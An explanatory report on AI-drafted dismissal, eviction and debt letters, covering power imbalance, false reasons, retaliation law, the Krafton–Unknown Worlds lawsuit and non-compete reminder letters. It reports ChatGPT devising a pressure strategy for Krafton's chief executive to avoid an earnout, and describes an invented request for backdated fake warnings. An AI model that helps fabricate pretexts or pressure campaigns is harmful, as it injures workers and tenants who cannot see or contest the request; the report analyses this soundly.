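# AI-drafted messages from employers, landlords and creditors to workers, tenants and debtors

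## What makes a message from an employer, landlord or creditor different from other letters?

Employers, landlords and creditors regularly write to people who depend on them, to warn a worker about lateness, chase late rent or demand payment of a bill. Some now leave the first draft to an *assistant*, a general AI system that writes text on request, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. The *sender* is the employer, landlord or creditor who asks for the text and sends it, and the *recipient* is the worker, tenant or debtor who gets it. The assistant has only the sender's account to work from. If a manager types that an employee missed three shifts without calling, the assistant has no way to learn that she called twice and reached a full voicemail box.

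Most of these messages are lawful, and many help the recipient. A café owner asks for a written warning to a barista who arrived late on four mornings in March, and the draft lists the dates, restates the opening time and invites her to explain. A landlord wants a reminder that April's rent was due on the 1st, with the amount and a number to call if money is short. A dentist's office needs a payment demand that identifies the treatment, the sum outstanding and how to dispute it. *Generative AI for Property Managers*, a guide from the National Association of Realtors, the US trade body for estate agents, suggests using ChatGPT to write an "empathetic but firm" email to a tenant with overdue rent. Such an email may well be kinder than one an irritated landlord would write alone.

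Landlords also say they are slow to take legal action. Avail (2026), a company that sells rental software to small US landlords, surveyed 4,055 landlords online. When a tenant misses a payment, 78.3% said they respond with a step such as a text reminder or a payment plan, and only 0.81% said they begin with an eviction.

### Why the same sentence weighs more

"I need this sorted out by Friday" is a nuisance when it comes from a neighbour with a broken fence. A manager, landlord or creditor who writes the same sentence can respond to a missed deadline by ending the job, beginning an eviction or suing over the debt. The recipient can do little comparable in return. A worker can quit and a tenant can leave, but the employer will usually find another worker sooner than the worker finds another income. This difference in power, called *power asymmetry*, exists before the message is written.

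The sender also tends to know more about the law. Bouzekrai (2026), in *Your Landlord Has a Solicitor. You Have ChatGPT. We Need to Talk*, writes as a law student at a British university housing clinic. She says landlords can call on solicitors, letting agents and years of experience, while tenants are often dealing with the legal system for the first time, under stress and short of money.

A small, inexperienced landlord may know little more about notice periods than the tenant does, and may believe whatever the assistant writes. In Avail's survey, 47.4% of landlords had managed property for three years or less, and 72.6% had between one and four units. Inexperience partly excuses a landlord who gives the wrong notice period, but the tenant moves out just as early as if the landlord had lied.

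A lawyer could correct the mistake, but few people ask one. Legal Futures' *Fewer than one in ten people with legal problems see a lawyer*, a British trade-press report on a large study, gives cost as one reason. Cost put off about a quarter of the people who had found independent help from someone other than a lawyer, particularly in family and employment disputes. The researchers doubted that cheaper lawyers alone would change much, because many people never think of their problem as a legal one. A debtor who reads a payment demand as a plain statement of fact won't think to ask a lawyer about it, even if the advice is cheap.

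Fear of reprisal also sets these messages apart. HRreview's *Employees 'stay silent' over harmful AI errors at work* describes a survey of 2,400 executives and employees in which three in ten employees felt unsafe reporting harmful AI behaviour to their employer, for fear of retaliation, while 90% of executives believed employees were comfortable raising such concerns. The question was about faulty AI systems, so the figures apply only loosely to dismissal letters and wage disputes. Still, if executives misjudge employees' fear that badly, they may also misjudge how frightening their own letters are.

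These pressures work together. A tenant may think it 70% likely that her landlord has the law wrong, which on the merits is reason to stay and argue. But if she stays and the landlord is right, she may face a court case, a bill for costs and an eviction record that the next landlord will find, and she can't afford to find out who is right. So a false statement in the landlord's letter may lead her to leave even if she doesn't believe it, because the risk of testing it is too great.

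### The legal vocabulary

Most of the United States follows *at-will employment* by default, which means either side can end the job at any time, for no reason or for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Many other countries expect the employer to have a fair reason, at least once the worker has served a qualifying period. The same dismissal letter can therefore be adequate in one *jurisdiction* (the country, state or city whose law governs the parties) and defective in another.

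*Retaliation* means punishing someone for using a legal right. An employer retaliates when it cuts a cook's hours because she reported unpaid wages to a labour inspector. At-will employment does not make this lawful.

A *statutory notice* is a warning that legislation requires the sender to give before a step such as a dismissal or an eviction takes effect, often in a set form and a minimum number of days ahead. Writing "FINAL NOTICE" in an email's subject line does not make the email a statutory notice, though a tenant may well take it for one.

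An *unenforceable term* is a part of a contract that a court would refuse to apply. It still appears in the contract the recipient signed, so a sender can quote it word for word.

### Four ways a message can wrong its recipient

The clearest wrong is a *false statement of law or fact*. For example, a landlord writes, "The law gives you three days to move out," when the statute gives thirty. The sender may or may not know that the statement is false.

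A message can contain a *misleading omission* even if every sentence in it is true. For example, a collector might write, "Pay just $50 today to show good faith on this old account," without mentioning that in some places a part payment restarts the period in which the creditor can sue. Omissions are harder to judge than falsehoods because senders have no general duty to list every defence the recipient has. An omission is wrong when the message will lead an ordinary reader to a false belief about something that matters to their decision, and the missing fact would have prevented it.

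An *unlawful threat* is a threat to do something that the sender has no right to do, or has no right to use as leverage. "Pay by Monday or I change the locks" is the standard example, since a landlord in most jurisdictions needs a court order first. "Pay by Monday or I file a claim in the small claims court" may frighten the tenant just as much, but it is an ordinary part of a payment demand if rent is due and the landlord means it. Tone is a poor guide to whether a threat is unlawful, because an AI assistant can phrase even the threat about the locks politely.

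The last is the *false reason*, which lawyers call a *pretext* when it hides the real motive for a dismissal or an eviction. An employer writes "We are eliminating your position" to a machinist who called the safety inspector last week, and then advertises the same job. The message may contain no threat or legal error, but it keeps the machinist from seeing that he might have a claim for retaliation.

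The likely source of a fault in these letters depends on the kind of fault. An assistant can give a wrong deadline or leave out a crucial fact without being asked to, for instance by assuming that another state's law applies, so a decent sender may end up with a harmful letter. A false reason nearly always comes from the sender, who knows the real one, and a draft that faithfully follows the sender's request can then wrong the recipient.

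### How often senders use assistants

No good figure exists for the share of dismissal letters, eviction notices or payment demands that an AI assistant drafted. Companies with something to sell ran or paid for most of the surveys on closely related questions.

The closest figure for managers comes from *When AI Sends the Layoff Email*, a survey of 250 US managers and 750 employees by ZeroBounce, which sells email software. The company does not explain how it recruited respondents. Of the managers, 17% (about 43 people) had used AI to draft or revise a layoff email, and 41% had used it on a performance review. The 17% seems to include managers who have never laid anyone off in the total, so the rate among those who have written a layoff email could be higher.

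Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired* has a larger sample. The résumé website commissioned Pollfish, an online polling platform, to survey 1,342 US managers in June 2025. About 65% used AI at work, and 94% of those used it for decisions about the people who report to them. Of that second group, 88%, or a little over half of all the managers surveyed, used it to draft performance improvement plans. These plans list a worker's failings and set a deadline for fixing them, and they often come shortly before a dismissal. The survey included only managers with a household income of at least $75,000, at least an associate degree and a workplace of more than 11 employees. It therefore excluded owners of very small businesses, who perhaps have the most reason to use ChatGPT because they have no personnel department.

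As Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (2025) cautions, Resume Builder's data do not show what the managers actually did: some may have organised notes for a review, and others may have asked a chatbot whom to dismiss. A newer poll has the same weakness. ResumeTemplates.com, another résumé site, paid for the July 2026 Pollfish survey behind *3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off* (2026), in which 58% of 1,000 managers said they use AI to help decide firings. All 1,000 worked at companies with more than 500 employees and already used AI for decisions about staff, so the result does not represent managers in general. Deciding on a dismissal is also a different task from writing the letter.

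Avail's survey of landlords found that 14.7% use AI to draft legal notices or lease language, and 21.2% use it for landlord-tenant problems and local rules. Avail does not say how it recruited respondents. If they were its own customers, they are probably more comfortable with software than most landlords. It is also unclear whether the percentages refer to all 4,055 respondents or only to those who use AI.

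In the second quarter of 2026, 56.5% of US workers in real estate, rental and leasing used generative AI for their job, up from 42.2% a year earlier, according to a nationally representative survey of working-age adults (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). This is the best-sampled figure in this area, but it covers any use of generative AI at work, including for property listings, and not just messages to tenants. It also leaves out landlords who work in other industries, such as a nurse or electrician who lets out one flat, because the survey counts people by the industry they work in.

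Figures for debt collectors look far higher and need the most care. *How AI Is Transforming Debt Collection* (2026), a web report by the Kaplan Group, a collection agency, states that AI use in the industry rose from 49% of firms in 2023 to 93% in 2025, and attributes the figures to TransUnion, the credit bureau. It also states that 7% of firms have no plans to deploy AI, so the 93% appears to include firms that only intend to. RMAI, a trade association for the receivables industry, carries a sponsored notice of the annual report, and the notice describes nearly 95% as "adopting or exploring AI".

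"AI" here also covers models that predict which debtors will pay and automated negotiators that set up payment plans, and neither necessarily involves an assistant drafting a letter. The upward trend is also uncertain because the sample changed. TransUnion's *More Than Half of Debt Collection Companies Saw Increased Volume of Accounts* (2025) describes the 2024 sample as 225 collection professionals, with a different mix of firms from the year before and 300% more debt buyers.

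*Legal Guidance in the Wild* (2026) analyses 2,122 conversations between users and chatbots. Users sought practical or personal legal guidance in 972 of them. Employment and labour was the main topic of 87 of those 972 (9.0%), but the topic label alone doesn't distinguish workers who fear dismissal from managers who are planning one.

### Recipients use the same tools

Workers, tenants and debtors also ask assistants for help, and the evidence on this is somewhat better. The British law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people across the UK for *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026). Of the 1,428 who had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 had discussed it with a chatbot. The topics in the full report, *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, include evictions, tenancy deposits, dismissal and debt collection.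 Seventy-seven participants shared their transcripts. According to Local Government Lawyer, they commonly asked for explanations of jargon, drafts of complaints and emails, and reassurance. Some said they were worried about losing their job or frightened of court.

The law firm Irwin Mitchell polled 200 personnel managers for *Over half of UK businesses suspect AI is behind employee complaints* (2025), and 60% suspected that AI had been used in at least one recent employee grievance. The poll measures suspicion, which a formal tone alone might arouse. In Ireland, complaints to the Workplace Relations Commission, the state body for employment disputes, rose from 7,316 in 2024 to 10,559 in 2025. In The Irish Times' *AI tools make it ‘quicker and easier’ to submit worker grievance claims* (2026), an executive at an employment-law firm attributes part of the rise to AI tools. The commission pointed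 to new kinds of dispute and better awareness of rights. The totals don't show which explanation is right.

AI tools do not always serve recipients well. A tenant came to Bouzekrai's clinic with nine legal grounds against her landlord, apparently from an AI system, but only the claim about her deposit was still feasible. In *Tenants, ChatGPT and the Private Rented Sector*, Lewis, a director of a Welsh letting agency, describes a tenant's polished email that cited one law that never existed, another that had long since been replaced and a third that applies only in England. He adds that landlords "undoubtedly" use ChatGPT too, but gives no count.

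Apart from Bouzekrai, the people who tell such stories mostly represent employers or landlords. They remember the letters that wasted their time and have less reason to write about an accurate letter that got a tenant her deposit back.

Both sides in a dispute may now use an AI assistant. In *Breaking the AI loop in grievances*, an article for the personnel-information company Brightmine, Mason (2026) describes staff who use AI to decode complaints that workers wrote with AI. In *How Should Landlords Respond to AI-Generated Tenant Complaints?*, Shepperson (2026) advises landlords to have an assistant sort a tenant's allegations into a table, then to check the law against official guidance and pay for specialist advice if possession or substantial compensation is at stake. A landlord who receives a mistaken letter usually has time to do this, but a tenant whose landlord's letter gives her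 three days when the law gives her thirty may have moved out before she finds anyone to check it.

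## How can an assistant help to build a false reason for a dismissal or an eviction?

A manager who wants to dismiss a worker for complaining to an inspector has to put some other reason in the letter. An assistant can suggest one, write up minor lapses as formal warnings, or plan the steps that lead to the dismissal. Managers could always ask a lawyer or a colleague for the same help, but the lawyer may refuse and the colleague may know that the worker did nothing wrong, while the assistant has only what the manager types.

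Even an employer who can dismiss workers at will can benefit from giving a false reason. If a worker loses her job soon after making a complaint, she can argue in court that she was fired for complaining, and the employer then needs a different explanation. A dismissal letter that blames lateness may also discourage her from suing at all if she was in fact late a few times.

### How courts test the stated reason

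Employers rarely admit to retaliation, so courts have to infer the motive. US courts usually do this in three steps, which the Supreme Court set out in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). In that case, an aircraft maker had refused to rehire a mechanic who had taken part in civil rights protests against it.

In a retaliation case, the worker must first show that she used a legal right, that the employer then harmed her, for example by dismissing her, and that there is some sign of a link between the two. The employer must then give a lawful reason, such as lateness, but doesn't yet have to prove that it was the real one. The worker then has to persuade the court that the reason is a pretext and that the employer was punishing her for using that right.

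A worker who proves that the employer lied about the reason for a dismissal may still lose the case. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a judge or jury who disbelieves the stated reason may infer an illegal motive but doesn't have to. An owner might invent poor performance to give the job to his nephew, for example, which is unfair but usually lawful.

The required link between a complaint and a dismissal varies by statute. Under Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, the worker has to show that she would have kept her job if she had not complained. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies, she has to show only that her report contributed to the dismissal. The employer then has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

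Timing is often the first evidence a worker has. A dismissal looks suspicious a week after the employer learns of a complaint, but less suspicious if months have passed. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the Supreme Court said that a worker who relies on timing alone must show a very short gap between the two events, and that twenty months was far too long. It also held that an employer may take a step it was already considering before it heard of the complaint.

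Comparing the worker with her colleagues can give better evidence that the stated reason is false. If five people on a shift were late equally often and only the one who complained lost her job, lateness is a weak explanation for her dismissal. Employers usually reply that the others had different jobs, supervisors or records. The worker often can't check this until a lawsuit forces the employer to hand over its files.

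Courts also grow suspicious when the explanation changes. For example, an employer might give lateness as the reason in the dismissal letter and then tell the unemployment office that it was restructuring, and the manager might later testify that the worker was rude. An honest employer may have had several reasons and mentioned only one, so a new reason doesn't prove a lie, but the worker can question it.

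### When an eviction follows a complaint

Most US states forbid landlords to evict a tenant for reporting unsafe housing. Motive is as hard to prove in an eviction as in a dismissal, so some states help the tenant with a *presumption of retaliation*. If the landlord gives notice within a set period after the complaint, the court assumes the landlord is retaliating unless the landlord shows otherwise. The period is six months in Massachusetts and one year in New York.

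Suppose a tenant in Boston calls the city's inspectors about a broken boiler on 10 January, and on 8 March her landlord gives her notice because he plans to renovate. Since the notice came within six months of her call, Massachusetts law presumes retaliation. The landlord has to show by clear and convincing evidence that he had a sufficient independent reason and would have given the same notice at the same time even if she had not called. In a state with no such presumption, the tenant would normally have to prove that he was retaliating.

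Neither the Massachusetts nor the New York presumption covers evictions for unpaid rent. A landlord's claim that the tenant owes rent can therefore change who has the burden of proof, and a false figure for the arrears may harm the tenant more than an angry paragraph about the inspector.

### One dismissal letter, two histories

In an invented example, Rosa packs orders in a warehouse where the shift starts at 7:00. She arrives at 7:15 on 9 and 23 February. On 2 March she reports unpaid overtime to the state labour department, and her manager finds out on 5 March. She is late again on 12 and 26 March. On 27 March she receives a letter dismissing her "because of repeated lateness after three written warnings".

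| | An honest record | A record made to order |
|---|---|---|
| February | The manager gives Rosa a written warning after each late arrival, as he does with other packers. | The manager says nothing about lateness to Rosa or anyone else. |
| Request to the assistant | 13 March: "Draft a third warning for Rosa, who came in at 7:15 yesterday. The first two are attached. Ask if there's anything we should know." | 6 March: "Rosa reported us to the labour department and I want her out this month. Write three lateness warnings, two from February and one for next week." |
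| Warnings | Rosa gets the third warning on 13 March and has a chance to explain. | Rosa sees all three warnings for the first time on 27 March. |
| Dismissal | The manager dismisses her after the fourth late arrival, as he has dismissed others. | The manager dismisses her on the date he had in mind from the start. |

The dismissal letter is the same in both histories, so an assistant that saw only a request for the letter could not tell them apart. Rosa could begin a retaliation case in either history, because she lost her job 22 days after her manager learned of the complaint.

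She would probably lose with the honest record, because two of the warnings came before the complaint and the manager treated other packers the same way. He may well have been annoyed about the labour department, but that isn't enough if he would have dismissed her anyway.

Rosa can challenge the made-to-order record by saying that she never received a warning in February and by pointing to other late packers whom the manager left alone. His request to the assistant would also help her if a court could see it, because in it he gives his motive and asks for a warning about a late arrival that hasn't happened yet.

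A harder case lies between these two. Suppose the manager invents nothing, but on 6 March he starts writing down late arrivals, and only Rosa's. Every warning is then accurate, but the warnings can still be retaliation, because he began keeping track when she complained and ignored everyone else's lateness. An assistant that checked each sentence of the warnings against the time clock would find no mistake.

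### What an assistant can see in the request

The clearest sign of a false reason is that the decision came before it. An employer who writes "Find me grounds to let Rosa go" seems to have decided already, while one who writes "Rosa was late four times, what can I do?" is describing a problem and asking about the options. A landlord who writes "The woman in 2B called the city about the boiler, so give me a reason to end her lease" has stated his real reason and is asking for another.

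A request that leaves the assistant to supply the facts is nearly as clear a sign. A manager who wants a warning should be able to say what happened and when. If he asks the assistant to make up incidents, or to put last month's date on a document written today, the result will be false whatever his motive. A manager also reveals his purpose if he asks for a new reason because the worker has disproved the old one.

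A request that singles out one person is weaker evidence of a false reason. A manager who tells the assistant to "start a log of Rosa's breaks" may have had complaints about her breaks, or may be angry about the labour department. Asking whether other packers get the same treatment would help the assistant tell which.

A recent complaint alone proves very little. People who complain can also be late, steal or stop paying rent, and a manager who mentions the complaint may be trying to avoid retaliation. "She has a wage claim open, so I want to be sure this warning is fair" contains the same fact as the request to get Rosa out by the end of the month. An assistant that treated every mention of a complaint as a bad sign would discourage careful managers, and others would leave the complaint out of their requests.

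The signs can also be spread over several messages. A sender may ask whether he can avoid an obligation, hear that he probably can't, and come back later for a plan to put pressure on the people he owes it to. Each message could pass for an ordinary request for business advice if the assistant looked at it on its own.

### How Krafton's chief executive used ChatGPT

A US lawsuit over three dismissals at a games studio revealed a sequence like this. Krafton, a South Korean publisher, had bought the studio, Unknown Worlds, in October 2021. Will (2026) decided the case, *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, as a vice chancellor (judge) of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears business disputes without a jury.

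Krafton paid $500 million upfront and promised up to $250 million more, depending on the studio's revenue. It would owe $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, so the payout would reach its limit at about $150 million of revenue. The founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and the chief executive, Ted Gill, were to keep control of the studio as long as any of them worked there. Krafton could dismiss them only for "cause", which the contract limited to serious wrongs such as fraud, intentional dishonesty, a felony or gross misconduct.

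These three had far more protection than Rosa. Their employment agreements made them at-will workers, but the purchase agreement gave them rights that few employees could negotiate. The case also depended on the purchase agreement rather than on retaliation law, since nobody claimed that Krafton was punishing them for a complaint to the authorities.

In May 2025 the studio was preparing to release an early version of its game *Subnautica 2* in August. Krafton's finance team forecast a payout of $191.8 million, or $242.2 million if sales went very well. Changhan Kim, Krafton's chief executive, felt he had overpaid for the studio and feared looking like a "pushover". Some Krafton executives said at a meeting late that month that the game wasn't ready. But Krafton's creative director thought it would be better to release the game that year, and another employee told a colleague he was starting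 to suspect excuses for not paying.

On 2 June Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned Kim that dismissing the three for cause would probably not cancel the payout and could lead to a lawsuit and bad publicity. *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, by Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger of the law firm Mayer Brown, attributes this warning to Krafton's legal team, but the opinion quotes it from Park's message.

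Kim then turned to ChatGPT. He complained in a message to Park that it, too, was starting to answer that the payout would be difficult to cancel. That message is the only evidence of ChatGPT's first answer. Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, so nobody can check how he put the question or what else ChatGPT told him.

Kim kept asking, and at ChatGPT's suggestion he set up a task force, Project X, to negotiate a deal over the payout or take over the studio. ChatGPT also wrote a strategy in case the talks failed. It advised Krafton to keep repeating that quality and the fans' trust came first, to take control of the game's code and publishing accounts, to prepare legal material, and to mix pressure with incentives so that moderates at the studio would push for a compromise. The strategy also covered a freeze on the payout, so Kim must have told ChatGPT that money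 was at stake.

Will found that Krafton followed most of this advice. It locked the studio out of its account on Steam, the largest online shop for its PC games. It also posted a message on the studio's website, falsely telling fans that the founders were considering an invitation to lead the new game again. Kim had suggested having ChatGPT draft the message. On 27 June, with negotiations stalled, Krafton's head of strategy told Kim that a takeover might be easier, and Kim replied, "Set a date."

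The dismissal letters went out on 1 July 2025. The only reason they gave was that the three intended to release the game too early, which would damage its reputation. Krafton removed them from the studio's board the same day and appointed a part-time chief executive who had never played one of its games.

The opinion doesn't say that ChatGPT wrote these letters or proposed the dismissals. The reason given in them resembles ChatGPT's advice to talk about quality and fans, but Krafton executives were already calling the game unready in May, before Kim had the strategy. *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, calls Gill's dismissal "ChatGPT-informed". That fairly describes the campaign as a whole, but there is little evidence that ChatGPT supplied the false reason. It more clearly contributed by giving Kim a plan after Park and its own earlier answer had discouraged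 him.

### Reasons found after the decision

Fortis Advisors, which represented the studio's former shareholders, sued on 10 July 2025. Krafton repeated in its August reply that it had dismissed the three over the early release. By September it was offering other reasons, claiming that the founders had abandoned their jobs while Gill covered for them and that all three had taken company data. By the trial in November it no longer relied on the state of the game.

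To show cause, Krafton had to prove an "intentional act of dishonesty". Will interpreted this as requiring a conscious aim to deceive. Krafton argued that any deliberate act was enough, but Will thought a deliberate act could be mistaken or unauthorised without being dishonest.

The founders had stepped back. Cleveland worked about four hours a week, mostly on a planned *Subnautica* film, and both founders had cut their pay from nearly $400,000 to $100,000. But they had done it openly. Park had discussed the changes with Gill and Kim, and Krafton's own finance team had processed the lower salaries.

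Their copying of data looked worse. McGuire had downloaded 99,902 files and Cleveland 72,140. Gill had exported his email and other company records, and told an IT manager that he was "just backing a few things up". The judge called the downloads wrong, but she believed the three when they said they feared a lockout and wanted to protect the studio's work. She also noted that they had kept the material confidential and returned it, so she found no intent to deceive here either.

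She added that the new reasons would have failed even if they had met the definition of cause. Under a contract rule called *mend the hold*, a party that gives one reason for its conduct can't switch during a lawsuit to another reason it already knew about. Krafton had known of the founders' smaller roles by June but didn't mention them in its letters.

Krafton learned of the downloads only after the dismissals, so they came under a different rule, the one on *after-acquired evidence*. It lets an employer rely on misconduct discovered later only if the employer would have dismissed the person for that misconduct alone. Will didn't believe that Krafton would have removed the leaders of a $500 million acquisition over a data backup and an evasive answer to an IT manager. She concluded that Krafton wanted to avoid the payout and had looked for a pretext.

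Rosa would face different rules. If she sued for retaliation, her employer could usually add new reasons during the case, though each change would make the employer less believable. Misconduct discovered after the dismissal would not excuse the retaliation. The Supreme Court settled this for a discrimination claim in *McKennon v. Nashville Banner Publishing Co.* (1995). During that lawsuit, a newspaper learned that a secretary it had dismissed had earlier copied confidential documents. Her claim survived because the newspaper could not have dismissed her for something it didn't yet know. The discovery could still reduce what she won, typically by ruling out reinstatement and ending her back pay on the day the employer found out.

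Rosa would also have to prove that lateness was a pretext, whereas Krafton had to prove that it had cause. The judge in Delaware had 17 deposition transcripts and 1,538 joint exhibits, including private messages between executives. Few warehouse workers could pay for a search on that scale, and without one Rosa might never learn what her manager had asked an assistant to write.

Dhanawade and colleagues say the court expressly relied on the ChatGPT exchanges to establish the pretext. The exchanges support that finding, but it also rests on the payout forecasts, the executives' messages to each other and the change of reasons. The judge might well have reached the same result if Kim had never used ChatGPT.

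### The remedy and the settlement

In her ruling of 16 March 2026, Will gave Gill his job back, with control over the game's release. She did not reinstate the founders, because they had already left the running of the studio to Gill, and the contract required only one of the three to stay. She also declined to return any of them to the board, since Krafton owned the studio and could choose its directors. But she ordered Krafton to restore Gill's access to Steam and barred it from using the board to block the release.

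The judge extended the deadline for earning the payout by 258 days, the time between Gill's dismissal and the ruling. That moved it to 15 September 2026, and the sellers could extend it again to March 2027. She left damages for a second phase. The purchase agreement provided for orders of this kind. But when an employer breaks an ordinary employment contract, courts seldom force it to take the worker back, although a worker who proves retaliation can sometimes get her job back under the statute.

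Krafton said it disagreed with the ruling and would explore "all legal avenues", as PC Gamer's *Subnautica 2 set for early access release in May* reports. It also confirmed that Gill's replacement had told staff the game would come out in May. According to VGC's *Reinstated Subnautica 2 studio CEO says publisher Krafton ‘self-servingly’ chose its release*, the dismissed executives' lawyers told the court that this announcement defied its order, because the decision on the release now belonged to Gill. Krafton's lawyers replied that the message only celebrated work the team had finished before the ruling.

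The two sides settled on 1 July 2026, exactly a year after the dismissal letters, and Gill left the studio again (Holt, 2026, *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again*). Krafton disclosed that the plaintiffs had withdrawn the suit by agreement but did not reveal the terms (문, 2026, *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의*). The game had already sold more than four million copies in its first week. Gill said the team would receive significantly more than the original agreement promised, and that everyone at the studio would share in the bonus, including people who had joined after the 2021 sale (GamesRadar+, *Subnautica 2 devs win*).

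## Can a letter about an unenforceable non-compete keep a worker from changing jobs?

An employer can mislead a worker by accurately quoting an unenforceable term in her contract. Suppose Dana, who sells dental supplies in Sacramento, says she is leaving for a rival firm. Her contract contains a *non-compete*, a term that bars her from joining or starting a competitor for a year after she leaves. Her manager pastes the clause into ChatGPT and asks for a polite letter reminding her of it. The letter may quote the clause perfectly, but the clause is void under California law.

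Lawyers have long suspected that such clauses work mostly outside court. Harlan Blake, a law professor, wrote in 1960 that for each clause that reached a judge, thousands more intimidated workers who respected their contracts and competitors who feared legal trouble. Economic Innovation Group's *Noncompete Clauses* (2023), a guide for policymakers, repeats his warning and adds newer examples, such as a temporary packer at Amazon who earned $13 an hour. In the best test so far, *Clause and Effect* (2026), Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr made about 14,000 real job offers and later sent a letter much like Dana's to the people who took the job.

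Non-competes are common. In *Noncompete Agreements in the U.S. Labor Force*, Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020) analysed a survey of 11,505 people in the US labour force. About 18% had a non-compete at the time, and 38% had agreed to at least one in the past. Only 10% had negotiated over it. Starr later told the US Senate that 86% said their employer had promised them nothing for signing, though he cautioned that their starting pay might already have included compensation for it.

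### Where a non-compete binds

Most US states have traditionally decided case by case whether to enforce a non-compete, as Starr explains in a research brief. Courts ask whether the employer has something legitimate to protect, such as trade secrets or customer relationships, and whether the clause lasts longer, covers a wider area or bars more kinds of work than that protection requires. Florida is one of the states friendliest to employers. Under its statute, judges must ignore the hardship a non-compete causes the worker, and must narrow an excessive clause instead of throwing it out.

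Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain anyone from a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a company. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP* (2008), the state's Supreme Court refused to add an exception for narrow clauses. North Dakota and Oklahoma also refuse to enforce nearly all non-competes against employees, and Minnesota does the same for those signed since July 2023. Several other states ban non-competes only for workers who earn less than a set amount. According to Cowgill and colleagues, roughly a dozen states had banned non-competes for some or all workers by 2024.

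There is no federal ban on non-competes, so a worker's rights depend mostly on state law. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition, adopted a rule that would have banned nearly all non-competes nationwide from that September. It would also have forbidden employers to tell workers that a banned clause applied to them, which would have covered the letter to Dana. A federal judge in Texas set the rule aside in *Ryan LLC v. FTC* two weeks before it was due to take effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. The FTC can still bring cases against particular employers.

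### When the letter itself breaks the law

Void clauses often stay in contracts. Starr cites a 2019 study in which 29.3% of California firms still used non-competes for all their workers. An employer has little reason to remove a void clause if the worst that can happen is that a court ignores it. Some states therefore penalize employers for using a void clause at all.

California added two such provisions in January 2024. Section 16600.5 forbids employers to attempt to enforce a void non-compete, even if the worker signed it in another state. A worker can sue for her losses or for a court order, and the employer has to pay her lawyer if she wins. The text doesn't define "attempt to enforce". A demand that Dana turn down the new job would very likely count, but a polite reminder is less certain to.

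The other provision, Section 16600.1, makes it unlawful to put a void non-compete in an employment contract. It also required employers to notify workers with such a clause, individually and in writing, that the clause was void. Employers had until 14 February 2024 to notify current employees and former employees who had worked for them after 1 January 2022. Failing to send the notice counts as unfair competition, for which public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation. If Dana already worked for the company then, it should have told her in writing that her non-compete was void, which contradicts the letter her manager now wants to send.

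Colorado and Virginia also penalise employers for trying to enforce a banned non-compete. In Colorado, an employer that presents a void non-compete to a worker or tries to enforce it can owe her $5,000 plus her actual losses. Virginia prohibits employers from even threatening to enforce a non-compete against a low-wage employee, and the civil penalty is $10,000 for each violation. In many other states, an employer that overstates its non-compete in a letter faces no specific penalty.

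### An experiment with hidden and visible clauses

Workers with non-competes differ in many ways from those without, so simply comparing the two groups can mislead. Cowgill and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing at random who would be offered a non-compete. In 2023 they worked with two investment firms, which they call Firm A and Firm B. Firm A invited 13,851 freelance recruiters to read eight résumés and pick out promising candidates, with pay for up to one hour at a rate of either $25 or $60 an hour.

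Each recruiter received one of three contracts. The first had no non-compete. The second had what the researchers call a *hidden* non-compete, which was on the seventh of eight pages, where Firm A had put it in the past, and wasn't mentioned in the job offer. The third had a *salient* non-compete, which was mentioned in the offer and appeared on the first page with its own signature line. Both clauses barred the recruiter for six months from any competing business anywhere in the United States, in fields that ranged from finance and healthcare to philanthropy. All three contracts also contained a promise to keep Firm A's information confidential.

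Few people read the hidden clause. The typical recruiter who opened that contract spent about two seconds on page seven, and a third skipped the page, even though recruiters presumably know more about employment contracts than most workers do.

About 1,650 recruiters completed the task. Nearly four weeks later, Firm B offered them similar work at $27 or $62 an hour. The non-competes had no detectable effect on whether recruiters accepted. About 64% of those without a clause took the job, compared with 66% of those with a hidden clause and 69% of those with a salient one. The researchers also asked 33 US experts to forecast the result, and their average guesses were lower, at 48% for the hidden clause and 36% for the salient one.

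### What happened after the reminder

About four weeks after Firm B's offers, Firm A wrote to the recruiters it had hired, reminding them of their duty to keep its information confidential. For those with a non-compete, it added a paragraph stating that the clause prohibited them from working for any competing business for six months and listing the industries. Their letter continued, "We will monitor your compliance with these requirements." It did not mention a lawsuit or say whether any state's courts would enforce the clause. Two days later, Firm B told all the recruiters that it still wanted to work with them.

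This time the clauses made a large difference. After the letter, about 39% of the recruiters without a non-compete had an open contract with Firm B, compared with 27% of those with a salient clause and 17% of those with a hidden one.

The researchers emphasise falls of 36% for the salient clause and 52% for the hidden one. These figures come from a broader comparison of everyone who received Firm A's offer, including the large majority who never worked there. Including them keeps the groups fully random, but it mixes recruiters whom the letter put off with others whom the clause had already kept away from Firm A.

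Recruiters without a non-compete also became less likely to work for Firm B, from 64% before the letter to 39% after it. Some may have lost interest, and the confidentiality reminder may have worried others. Since Firm A sent everyone some kind of reminder, the experiment can't show how many would have left Firm B if no letter had come.

A smaller comparison gives better evidence of the letter's effect. It covers 314 recruiters who had signed without opening page seven, which contained a non-compete for some of them but not for others. Before the letter, neither group could have known from that page whether they were bound, and the two groups joined Firm B at statistically similar rates. After the letter, 38% of those without the clause were working for Firm B, and the share was 12 percentage points lower among those with it. Because the sample is small, the true gap could be anything from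 almost nothing to about 24 points.

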